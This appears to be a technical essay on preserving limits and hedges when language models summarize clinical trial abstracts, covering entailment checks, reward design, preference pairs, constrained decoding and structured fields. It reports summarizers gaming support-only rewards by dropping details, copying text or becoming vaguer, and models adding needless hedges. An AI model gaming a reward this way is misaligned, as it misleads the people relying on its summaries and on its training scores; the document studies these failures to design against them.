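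Letting a model revise its own answer after a check is more flexible. In a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues told four models where their sources conflicted and asked them to answer again. Among the questions with conflicts, the models corrected 37% to 74% of their wrong answers and changed 2% to 4% of their right answers to wrong ones. Revising prose can introduce errors in more ways than changing a multiple-choice answer, so a system that revises a summary should run the check again afterwards.

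### A second check, from source to summary

A check that tests only whether the source entails the summary cannot detect a missing caveat. "Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo" follows from the trial's conclusion no matter how many other results the summary omits. Even an empty summary would pass. The flaw is more serious if developers use entailment scores as a training reward, since a model could then get a high score by leaving things out.

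The remedy is to run a second check in the other direction. A model lists the source's main results and their limits, and the checker tests whether the summary entails each item. If two sentences entail each other, neither covers more than the other. Gunjal and Durrett used a two-way test like this to check whether two versions of a claim contained the same information.

Applied to the revised dulaglutide sentence, the second check finds what the first one passed:

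| In the investigators' conclusion | Does the revised sentence entail it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| young people with type 2 diabetes | yes | keep |
| better than placebo | yes | keep |
| 0.75 or 1.5 mg, once a week | no | restore |
| 26 weeks | no | restore |
| no change in BMI | no | restore |
| with or without metformin or basal insulin | no | restore if there is room |

Nearly every summary will fail this check on something, because it is shorter than its source. The checker therefore needs a rule for which omissions count. By the test proposed earlier, a limit should be restored if its absence would change what a reader believes or does. A fixed list of limits for treatment trials would make the decision more consistent than asking a model each time what is important.

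The second check also catches unnecessary caution. If the source states that a drug lowered blood sugar and the summary states that it may have, the source entails the summary but the summary does not entail the source.

A summary that passes both checks can still mislead through emphasis or what readers assume. *SoK* treats this as a limit of formal methods, since a reader can infer more than a logically sound claim supports. *The Warrant Gap* has a separate label for evidence that supports a claim until the reader learns of a missing condition, but it does not claim to solve that problem. A list of claims the study did not test may help, because the checker could ask whether a reader would wrongly conclude any of them.

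A useful experiment would start with accurate one-sentence summaries and change one thing at a time: remove a population, dose, comparator or duration, replace "some" with "most", change "was" to "is", or delete "may". Each version would go through both checks, along with harmless paraphrases to measure false alarms. Logically, the first check should miss most doses and durations dropped from past-tense sentences, and the second should catch them. If the first check catches them too, the checker is measuring similarity of meaning more than entailment, and its results on other sentences need a different interpretation.

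## Can a reward be designed to retain qualifiers?

Developers could design a reward for keeping qualifiers (a claim's limits and hedges), but no published experiment appears to have trained a summarizer on one. Existing rewards check whether the source supports what the summary states, and some also check how much of the source the summary covers. A reward for qualifiers would have to penalize missing limits directly. It would also have to penalize added hedges, because penalizing omissions alone would not discourage needless caution.

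### What happens when only support earns a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes summaries, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment checker to score one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward for a summary y of an article x was

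(1 − α) × log P(x entails y) + α × log(π_ref(y) / π(y))

P is the checker's probability, and the second term keeps the summarizer π close to π_ref, the model before this training. With α = 0.1, the checker accepted 95% of the summaries, up from 64%. Human raters were stricter, but the share of summaries they found fully supported rose from 27% to 57%.

The summaries also became less specific, and their average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from a run with α = 0.2 whose verdict changed during training, mostly from rejected to accepted. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail such as a place or a time. In 13 it had made a detail broader, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth".

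Some of the lost details may have been wrong, and removing those was right. But this reward gives a model no reason to include a correct detail, and each added detail is another chance for the checker to reject the sentence. Suppose a checker accepts each correct detail 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will accept a sentence with five correct details only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), so a vaguer sentence is less likely to be rejected.

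Answers shrank much further in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5 9B to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer went from 74 words to 14, and a measure of how many expected answers it contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The share of words copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%.

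Copying pays because a copied sentence is almost always supported. If c is the share of copied sentences, and s_copied and s_own are the shares of copied and original sentences that the source supports, then

reward = s_own + c × (s_copied − s_own)

In one set of human-labelled answers, the sources did not support 12.2% of the original sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. At those rates, a model that switched from copying nothing to copying everything would raise its reward from 87.8% to 98.1% without improving its own writing.

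Copying is not always bad in a trial summary, since copying the whole conclusion of the dulaglutide abstract would keep every limit in it. But a layperson needs plainer wording, and a summary that copied only "superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" would be just as well supported by the abstract while omitting those limits.

A summarizer trained this way also inherits its checker's errors, including the weaknesses with limits and hedges described in the previous section. Roit and colleagues looked at 39 summaries that raters had found unsupported. In 28, the model had added a small detail such as a name or a job title, and the checker had accepted most of these, so more training on that reward would not remove them. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tests models on turning research papers into policy briefs, reports that strong general models often label overstated claims as fully supported.

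Training can make such errors much more common. In small runs reported in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training against an imperfect checker raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### Rewarding coverage as well

The obvious remedy for short, empty summaries is to reward coverage too. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, did this for notes on conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o listed the claims in each conversation and in each note. Precision, P, was the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported, and recall, R, was the share of the conversation's claims that the note contained. The reward was

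10 × 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only if both are high. For each conversation, Llama 3.1 8B wrote three notes, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the three. Precision rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69. On a second dataset, which the model had not trained on, both also rose slightly.

Those scores come from the same method that supplied the reward, so a separate evaluation is more informative. GPT-5 judged the trained model's notes more complete and concise, but found little difference in factuality.

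Rewarding recall of claims would protect some qualifiers, since "the trial lasted 26 weeks" can be a claim of its own. But recall gives all claims equal weight, so a summary would score the same if it replaced the mention of a placebo with the number of study centres.

*SUMONE* (2026) trains a summarizer for the memory of AI agents. Its reward depends on how well hidden parts of the agent's history can be reconstructed from the summary. The reward adds precision and recall, then subtracts a penalty for length. A similar reward might suit trial summaries. A second model would read only the summary and answer questions such as "How long did the trial last?" and "What was the drug compared with?" If the summary left out a qualifier, the model would be unable to answer the question about it.

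Pham and colleagues kept the focus on support but changed which sentences are rewarded. Their method gives no reward to a sentence that the model copied, that says no more than the question did, or that the passages do not support. Training compares each sentence with every other sentence written for the same question, so a poor sentence is not rewarded for being part of a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

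This fixes the empty answers but not the missing limits, because a supported sentence in the model's own words would still earn full credit even if it left out the doses or the 26 weeks.

### A reward for retained limits

A reward could instead count the limits themselves. The version below is an illustration and not a tested method. If the source's claim has n relevant limits, and the summary keeps k of them and adds h hedges that the source does not contain, its score is

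k/n − λh

where λ is the penalty for each added hedge. The dulaglutide finding has five limits: the population, the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the phrase about metformin and insulin. Here are three possible summaries:

- **Broad:** "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes."
- **Specific:** "Over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide (0.75 or 1.5 mg) controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes."
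- **Hedged:** "The trial suggests that, over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide (0.75 or 1.5 mg) may control blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin."

| Summary | Limits kept | Hedges added | Score for limits alone | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Specific | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
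| Hedged | 5 of 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If only limits count, the hedged summary wins, although the investigators wrote that the drug "was superior". With the penalty, the specific summary wins.

If the penalty is below 0.1, the hedged summary still scores highest. Above 0.4, it scores worse than the broad one, so training would penalize two unnecessary hedges more than four missing limits. The safe range depends on how many limits the claim has. With five limits, a penalty of 0.2 per added hedge lowers the score as much as losing one limit, but with two limits, losing one lowers it by 0.5. Dividing the penalty by n as well would keep the ratio between the two constant.

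By the formula given earlier for the best possible summarizer, if β = 0.1, even a gap of 0.2 between two summaries' scores multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by e², or about 7.4. The odds would shift by that factor towards the specific summary with the penalty, and towards the hedged one without it.

The score has other gaps that a model could exploit. It doesn't penalize invented claims, so a model could add "safe" to the broad summary without losing points. A support check could fix this by setting the score to zero if any claim lacks support in the source. A summary could also get full marks by mentioning a placebo, two doses and 26 weeks without stating what the drug did, so a limit should count only if the summary attaches it to the finding. Without a word limit, a model could also score highly by copying the entire abstract.

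The reward should count any hedges in the source among the items to keep. Otherwise a summarizer could turn "may help" into "helps" without losing any points.

A model would have to do the scoring, and its questions need to cover both overstated and understated certainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers a checklist with six questions about a summary's certainty. Four cover only overstatement, such as omitting "may" or "suggests". One, about probabilities, could catch a shift either way, and none is specifically about added hedges. A reward built from this checklist would mostly push summaries towards caution.

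The list of relevant limits also has to be right. Jhaveri and colleagues extracted the claims in each conversation once and stored them for reuse. Doing the same for the limits in trial abstracts would let people check each list before training, which would take far less work than checking every summary the model writes.

### Training on good rewrites

A developer could skip the reward and fine-tune a model on abstracts paired with summaries that keep the limits on the abstracts' claims. A capable model could draft these summaries, and people could correct them. The drafting prompt could be based on one that Liu and colleagues used for plain-language summaries, which tells the writer to keep "reported values, units, and statistical qualifiers" and not to strengthen claims. The new prompt should also tell the writer not to weaken them.

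*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) controls the examples more closely by fine-tuning models on answers in which only the hedging has been changed. Those hedges express the model's own uncertainty, but the same approach could restore a source's hedges to a summary that had lost them.

Choosing better examples from an existing dataset takes less work than writing new ones, but the evidence that it helps is modest. Roit and colleagues discarded the 40% of training examples whose summaries their checker rejected. People found 31% of the resulting model's summaries fully supported, compared with 27% without the filter, a difference within the margin of error. With reinforcement learning using the same checker, the figure was 57%. *Less is More* (2026) studies similar selection for scientific summaries, based on how well each paper supports its own abstract.

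Fine-tuning is particularly weak at teaching limits such as "over 26 weeks," because it rewards the model for predicting every word of the example, and the limit is only three words out of more than twenty. A model can imitate the rest of the sentence very well and still be unreliable on those three.

### Preference pairs that differ in one limit

Preference training can specifically reward keeping a qualifier. Each pair would contain two summaries of the same abstract that differ only in whether they preserve one limit on a claim, and the faithful version would always be marked as preferred. No human raters would choose between them, so a rater's taste for confident wording could not affect the result.

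Suppose that a reward model's score were a simple weighted sum:

r(y) = w₁ × limits kept + w₂ × length + w₃ × fluency

Training on a pair depends only on the difference between the two scores. If both summaries are equally long and fluent, the length and fluency terms cancel and only w₁ is left, so the model can learn nothing about length or style from that pair.

Simply deleting a limit would spoil this, because the preferred summary would always be the longer one. Some pairs should therefore replace the limit with an uninformative phrase of the same length, and others should have a preferred version that is shorter:

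| What differs | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | "better than placebo over 26 weeks" | "better than placebo in this trial" |
| Tense | "was superior to placebo" | "is superior to placebo" |
| Quantifier | "some patients improved" | "most patients improved" |
| Lost hedge | "COPD may explain the finding" | "COPD explains the finding" |
| Added hedge | "controlled blood sugar" | "may have controlled blood sugar" |

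A model could still learn the wrong lesson, for instance that summaries with numbers are better. To prevent that, some pairs should use an abstract that gives no duration, and the rejected summary should include a made-up one.

Real models are more complex than simple weighted sums, and Pham and colleagues found that matching the pairs only partly controls what a model learns. When they trained Qwen3.5 9B on pairs in which the better-supported answer was preferred, copying rose from 39% to 53%. When the two answers in each pair copied about equally, it rose to 45%, so matching removed more than half of the unwanted increase. Those answers still differed in many other ways, and pairs that differ in a single phrase might do better.

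Producing the pairs is fairly easy if the source has clearly marked limits. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes instructions for generating finance texts with at least three or four narrow claims each, such as a 12% rise in the use of a service "among retail clients in the APAC region during Q3 2025". If the limits are marked, a program can remove them one at a time. Artificial texts could supply much of the training set, but they can't replace real abstracts, where a limit may be spread over several sentences.

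Real text is harder to edit cleanly. To test how AI reviewers respond to qualifications, Liao and colleagues had Grok 4.7 delete only the qualifying part of each sentence that another model had flagged for an unsupported qualification. This lowered the rate of such qualifications by 76% to 93%, depending on who wrote the text, so some remained.

Each pair therefore needs checking. A program can confirm that the two versions differ only in the intended words, and entailment checks in both directions can test whether the meaning changed as intended. For hedges, the side-by-side judge that Belem and colleagues validated against human ratings could confirm which version expresses more certainty. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a classifier of claim strength, trained on 4,500 labelled findings and 200 pairs labelled for exaggeration, which could provide a second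 check. People should still read a sample, because these tools may miss the same errors.

The best test of the training would leave out one kind of qualifier, such as dose. If a model trained on durations, tenses and hedges also ranks a summary that keeps the dose above one that drops it, the model has learned something general about qualifiers rather than just a list of phrases.

### Summaries that become too narrow

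A reward that works too well could produce summaries that are narrower or more hesitant than their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee call it undergeneralization when a summary turns a generalized conclusion into a restricted one. Their counts look small. With the simple prompt, the six newer models each did this to between two and five of the 100 medical abstracts. But only 20 of those abstracts contained a generalized conclusion to begin with. The table shows both errors as a share of the abstracts in which each could occur:

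| Model and prompt | Restricted conclusions broadened | Generalized conclusions narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, simple | 10 of 92 (11%) | 13 of 108 (12%) |
| LLaMA 2 70B, simple | 43 of 92 (47%) | 17 of 108 (16%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, simple | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 26 of 80 (33%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| DeepSeek, accuracy | 67 of 80 (84%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

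Most models broadened conclusions much more often than they narrowed them, but the two Claude models in the table did both about equally often. Claude 2's summaries had almost the same number of broad conclusions as the original abstracts, even though it changed the scope of 23 of the 200. A reward based on totals would have given it a nearly perfect score. In this coding, narrowing usually means changing the present tense to the past, which seldom harms a reader.

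Unnecessary qualifications are a greater concern, and they became more common in successive GPT models. In the peer-review test by Liao and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o's revisions of paragraphs that analyse results had 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, the same as the originals. The rate was 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 1.30 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also weakened 38% of the original claims or limited them to the tested settings, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. The researchers could not tell what in the models' training caused this.

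Of the 60 added qualifications that two PhD students checked, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

AI reviewers nevertheless rewarded the qualifications. When Grok deleted them, two reviewing models lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10 and their soundness scores by 1.12. The scores fell further when more words were deleted, so part of the drop may reflect lost content. Four human readers compared paragraphs that had only been polished with ones that Astra had revised to address reviewers' concerns. They found the revised paragraphs harder to read and rated the authors as less certain, at 3.4 instead of 4.4 out of 5. A developer who used such a reviewing model as the reward would probably train a summarizer to hedge more than its readers need.

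Models do not always preserve uncertainty when asked to. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarize 1,200 clinical documents for doctors or rewrite them for patients. With a plain prompt, 38% to 45% of the findings that the models kept became definite assertions, and only 1% to 2% became more hedged than in the source. When the models were told to preserve uncertain statements, 24% to 40% became definite, and less than 2% became more hedged. A rule-based program labelled the findings, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample of its labels correct, so small differences mean little.

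The difference is probably because Du and colleagues asked the models to match the source, not to withstand criticism. A reward for retained qualifiers should likewise measure only agreement with the source, penalizing both dropped and added qualifiers.

### What a fair test would measure

The closest experiments to date did not reward models for retaining qualifiers. Roit and colleagues rewarded entailment, and Jhaveri and colleagues rewarded claims. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) is about how confident a model is in its own answers. Du and colleagues suggest preference training with rewards that take uncertainty into account, but only as future work.

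One of their results makes the idea look promising. When asked directly how certain a clinical statement was, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in 78% of cases, but its ordinary summaries preserved the level of certainty for only 46% of the findings they included. Since the model can often recognize a qualifier, training may only need to make it keep the qualifier when it summarizes.

A fair test would train four copies of one open model on the same abstracts: one with a reward for support alone, one with a reward for retained limits, one with a reward for retained limits plus the penalty for hedges, and one by fine-tuning on good rewrites. All copies should write to the same word limit. The test should also include the untrained model with a detailed prompt, because there is little reason to train a model if a prompt works as well.

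The test should use new abstracts, including some from fields that were not in the training set and some with broad claims. It should report how often summaries lose, change or invent each kind of limit, with separate rates for lost and added hedges. It should also count the findings that summaries omit, because a summarizer could avoid every error about an uncertain finding by never mentioning it. In the study by Du and colleagues, models given a plain prompt left out between 45% and 67% of the findings.

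The checker that supplied the reward should not also judge the outcome. Pham and colleagues used a judge from a different model family and had people label some of the answers. People could also read trial summaries and then answer questions, such as whether the drug beat a rival treatment or how long its benefit is known to last. If summaries keep more qualifiers under the new reward but readers' answers do not improve, the summarizer has probably learned to raise its score without informing readers any better.

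## Can decoding be made to keep quantifiers and other limits?

Decoding can force a word such as "some" into a summary, but it can't ensure that the word limits the right claim. No one appears to have tested a decoder built to keep the limits on research claims. The simplest change, setting the temperature to 0, was associated with fewer generalized summaries in one study and more inflated certainty in another. Users of ordinary chatbots can instead generate several summaries and choose one with a check, or have the limits recorded in labelled fields before the summary is written. The evidence for labelled fields is promising, but it comes from AI memory systems, not summaries.

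### Temperature 0 is not a dependable remedy

Peters and Chin-Yee produced 400 of their 4,300 abstract summaries at temperature 0. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7 (odds ratio 0.24, from a coefficient of −1.432). A model that drew generalized conclusions in half of its summaries at 0.7 would do so in about 19% at 0. They therefore suggest a temperature of 0 for high-stakes summaries.

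Their tables give no counts for temperature 0, so it is unclear which models account for the drop. If the temperature 0 coefficient comes from the same regression as the coefficient comparing all summaries with the abstracts (0.693), the two add up to −0.739, an odds ratio of 0.48. Oddly, summaries at temperature 0 would then have contained generalized conclusions less often than the abstracts, so they would have narrowed claims rather than preserved their scope.

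Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. They report that distortion was "consistently higher" under greedy decoding (temperature 0) and that most of the additional changes made the text more certain.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | summarize an abstract | paraphrase a one-sentence finding or rewrite it as news |
| Outcome | generics, present tense, recommendations | change in expressed certainty |
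| Models | some of those available through a developer interface by early 2025 | five models, four of them newer |
| Temperatures | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Result at 0 | odds 76% lower | distortion 9% to 20% higher |

Belem and colleagues don't say whether the increases of 9% to 20% are relative or in percentage points. The largest increase was for LLaMA 3.3 70B, whose distortion rate at temperature 1 averaged about 67% over the two tasks. An increase of 20 points would bring it to 87%, and a relative increase of 20% would bring it to 80%. Elsewhere they write "points" when they subtract one rate from another, which suggests that these increases are relative, but that is only a guess. They also write in their introduction that temperature had no significant effect for most models, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent increase. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but nothing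 in their results suggests that temperature 0 preserves certainty better.

The two studies can both be right, because a low temperature makes the most probable word even more probable. At temperature T, the decoding procedure raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "was" 60% and "is" 40% at temperature 1. At 0.7 the share of "was" rises to 64%, and at 0 it is 100%. If "is" had the 60% instead, temperature 0 would remove every "was".

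In an ordinary summary, the abstract's own "was" may often be the most probable word. Belem and colleagues used prompts that either discouraged copying or asked for a journalist's style, which may have made firmer wording more probable. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Users of ordinary chat windows can't change the temperature, and some newer models don't let programmers change it either. Kwon (2026) reports in *Explicit, Not Longer* that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects the setting.

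### Forcing the limits into a sentence

A decoder that preserves limits would work in four steps:

1. Extract the quantifier, population, tense and hedge from each claim in the source.
2. List acceptable wordings of each, such as "may have" and "might have".
3. While the model writes, favour words that begin or complete a missing item.
4. Accept a finished sentence only if it contains a wording from every list.

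The first step could adapt a prompt from *LOOMSUM* (2026) that tells a model to split a text into separate claims and preserve each claim's values, reporting periods, negation, attribution and hedging. *LOOMSUM* applies the prompt to finished summaries, but the same instructions should also work on an abstract.

The other steps resemble a method that Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, developed for required and forbidden words. Take the invented source sentence "Some patients with severe asthma may have benefited from the drug." The requirements could be:

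("some" or "a subset of") and ("severe asthma" or "severely asthmatic") and ("may have" or "might have")

The decoder looks for the sentence with the highest value of

probability of the sentence − λ′ × number of unmet requirements

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "The drug helped patients with severe asthma" and 0.05 to the faithful sentence. (Real sentences have far lower probabilities.) The first sentence lacks both the quantifier and the hedge. With a penalty of λ′ = 0.2 for each omission, it scores 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The faithful sentence has no penalty, so it scores higher, at 0.05.

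No decoder can compare every possible sentence, so this one extends several drafts a word at a time. It groups the drafts by the requirements they have met and keeps the best from each group. A draft that begins with "Some" can therefore survive beside a more probable one that begins with "The". Within a group, the decoder ranks drafts by

probability of the next word + λ × share of a required phrase written so far

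Here is how the faithful draft might develop:

| Draft so far | Model's most probable next word | Word the decoder favours |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | "The" | "Some", which meets the first requirement |
| "Some patients with" | "asthma" | "severe", which begins "severe asthma" |
| "Some patients with severe asthma" | "benefited" | "may", which begins "may have" |
| "Some patients with severe asthma may" | "benefit" | "have", which completes "may have" |
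| "Some patients with severe asthma may have" | "benefited" | "benefited", since nothing is missing |

In the third row, suppose "benefited" has a probability of 0.40 and "may" has 0.37. "May" is half of "may have", so with λ = 0.1 it gets a bonus of 0.05, which raises its score to 0.42, above that of "benefited".

A summary need not report every claim, so some requirements should apply only if the claim appears. The method allows this. The rule 'if the summary mentions blood sugar, it must include "26 weeks"' becomes

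(not "blood sugar") or "26 weeks"

The requirement is met until the model writes "blood sugar", and from then on it stays open until "26 weeks" appears.

The method works well for simple words. In one test, models had to write a sentence containing a few everyday words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". A version of GPT-2 trained for the task used 82.2% of the required words with ordinary decoding and 97.7% with the new method. For GPT-2 without that training, the share rose from 8.3% to 96.0%.

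### Why the right words are not enough

Lu and colleagues' method checks only whether a phrase occurs, not what it applies to. Suppose an abstract reports that "some patients improved on all measures". A summary that reads "all patients improved on some measures" contains the same words and would pass, although it makes a claim about every patient. Requiring the phrase "some patients" would exclude that summary, but it would also exclude one that used "some of the patients". In a longer summary, a "may" in a sentence about side effects could satisfy a requirement meant to keep "may" in the main result.

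The lists of acceptable wordings can never be complete. Kwon used a program with fixed lists to detect hedges and attributions, and it found only about half. In a pilot, another automatic scorer counted a hedge as lost when a model had only reworded "(unconfirmed)" as "pending confirmation". A decoder with the same gap would force a second hedge into a sentence that already had one, making the summary more cautious than its source.

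Requiring certain words can also make a text clumsy. Lu and colleagues note that some earlier methods met the easiest requirements too quickly, which made the language worse. Their method improved the automatic scores for wording in the everyday-words test. But each sentence in that test had to include only a few common words, while a trial result may need a dose, a comparator, a duration and two background treatments.

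Context-aware decoding avoids the lists. It computes the probability of each next word twice, with and without the source, and favours words that the source makes more likely. A common form scores each word by

(probability with the source)^(1+α) / (probability without it)^α

Suppose "helps" has a probability of 0.50 with the source and 0.60 without it, while "may" has 0.40 and 0.10. With α = 1, "helps" scores 0.42 and "may" scores 1.6, so "may" ranks higher. But the method does not identify which words limit a claim. If "may" were just as probable without the source, it would get no advantage.

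*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that context-aware decoding averaged 40.5 on three question-answering tests, compared with 37.9 for greedy decoding. In a separate comparison of chatbot replies, people preferred a newer method to context-aware decoding for creativity by 5.5 to 1. Neither result shows whether context-aware decoding keeps quantifiers or durations.

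All these methods need the model's word probabilities at every step. Anyone who runs an open model has them, but many commercial interfaces return only the finished text or the probabilities of the few most likely words. Some of these interfaces let programmers enforce an output format. Belem and colleagues used such a feature to make their judge return an explanation and one of five fixed answers. A developer could also use it to make a model fill in a "duration" field, but it wouldn't ensure that the duration is correct.

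### Generating several summaries and choosing one

A developer without access to word probabilities can still ask for several summaries and keep the one that does best on a scope check, such as the two-way entailment check described earlier. The certainty checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* could supplement that check. One of its questions is whether a summary presents a particular study's claim as a broader consensus.

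If each summary independently has a 10% chance of keeping every important limit, at least one of 16 will do so 81% of the time. If the chance is only 1%, that falls to 15%. This method gains almost nothing at temperature 0, because the summaries barely differ.

The check also has to be accurate. Suppose it passes 90% of faithful summaries and wrongly passes 10% of the others. If 10% of the candidates are faithful, half of those that pass will still lack a limit. If half are faithful, only 10% of those that pass will lack one. An instruction that names the limits is therefore worth using first, because it raises the share of faithful candidates.

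The most relevant recent test is by Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, who had models write 16 candidate summaries of each news article. They scored each candidate for support in the article and for agreement with 64 further summaries by the same model. After putting both scores on the same scale, they combined them as

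0.75 × agreement + 0.25 × support

In one set-up, this raised the summaries' average score on a separate automatic measure of factuality from 39.4 to 52.4 on one news dataset and from 16.9 to 27.8 on another. People also preferred the chosen summaries to those from other systems. But the researchers did not test whether the summaries kept the limits on claims.

Their formula could even favor summaries that omit limits. Agreement helps to remove errors that vary between candidates, such as an invented number, but not omissions that most candidates share. Suppose 12 of 16 summaries of the dulaglutide trial leave out its 26-week duration. The four that include it would tend to score lower on agreement, which counts three times as much as support. To preserve scope, a developer should rank candidates by comparing them with the source and use agreement only to break ties.

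### Storing the limits in fields

The other approach develops the fixed sentence with slots suggested earlier. The model writes down each limit under its own label and then composes the sentence from the labels. For the asthma example, the record could be:

> Quantifier: some
> Population: patients with severe asthma
> Result: benefited from the drug
> Certainty: may have

Each result gets its own record, so "some" can't move from the patients to the measures.

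The evidence comes from two studies of memory in AI agents, which condense conversations into short notes for later use. In the first, *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products a hedged remark that a colleague had been promoted. Both dropped the hedge in all five wordings tested, while a system that stored the original text kept it. After Kwon told the model that wrote the notes to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty, an agent using notes about uncertain hearsay made wrong decisions 10% of the time, down from 45%. The agent still acted on notes of statements that were originally confident.

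A separate warning label was less reliable. In a test on budget approvals, Kwon gave agents an incorrect budget figure, either alone or with a note that nobody had verified it. The note reduced wrong decisions from 67% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but left them at 66% for GPT-4o mini. This suggests that a certainty field should determine the claim's wording ("may have benefited") rather than appear as a tag beside a confident sentence. However, the readers in this test were models, and people may respond differently.

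The second study, *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested the fields directly. Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects such as office projects, medicine and news. Each appeared in two forms, with its source and certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the claim. A model then condensed the claim and seven unrelated notes into at most 25 or 12 words. Another model, which saw only the result, judged whether the claim appeared as a fact, appeared with a qualification or was missing. The table shows how often the qualification survived:

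| Model and claims | Labelled fields | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, first 60 claims | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, first 60 claims | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

Before testing the new claims, Kwon published the prediction and the rule for judging it. On Haiku, fields did better for 37 of the first 60 claims and worse for two.

In further tests, labels helped both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points, while padding the bracketed version with extra words helped neither. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences worked about as well as the fields, with no detectable difference on either model. So the labels may matter less than making the qualification explicit. Fields are still easier to check, because a simple program can do it, while checking free prose requires recognizing every possible hedge.

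Fields did poorly when sources disagreed, because there was only one slot for the source. A trial summary would have the same problem if two analyses gave different results, so the record should allow several values.

### How far the memory results apply to summaries

The memory tests had much tighter word limits than ordinary summarizing. A limit of 25 words for eight notes leaves about three words per note, whereas a two-sentence trial summary can use 30 words for one result. Kwon found only a small effect when more words were allowed, so the advantage of fields over ordinary notes could be much smaller for a summary of one abstract.

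The kind of text also affects how much is lost. Kwon cites earlier work in which 55% of notes drawn from conversational hearsay lost information about the claim's source or certainty, compared with 7% of those from business email. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that condensing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. Research abstracts use formal hedges, which may survive better than those in the remarks Kwon tested.

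Neither memory study measured the loss of a population, dose, comparator or duration. In the main field experiment, Kwon also filled in the fields by hand. A summarizer would have to extract them from an abstract and then turn them back into prose without losing any. In a pilot with ten records, a model filled in every field, but that doesn't show it would copy the right dose from a complicated trial. A wrong value is worse than a missing one, because a program that checks only for empty fields will accept it.

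Even so, fields have a practical advantage over choosing among candidates. They need one summary instead of 16, and a person can compare six or seven short entries with an abstract faster than they can judge a paragraph. The two methods also work well together. A developer could check the fields against the source once, have the model write several sentences from them, and keep the most readable one that contains every value. Checking a sentence against a short record is easier than checking it against a whole abstract.
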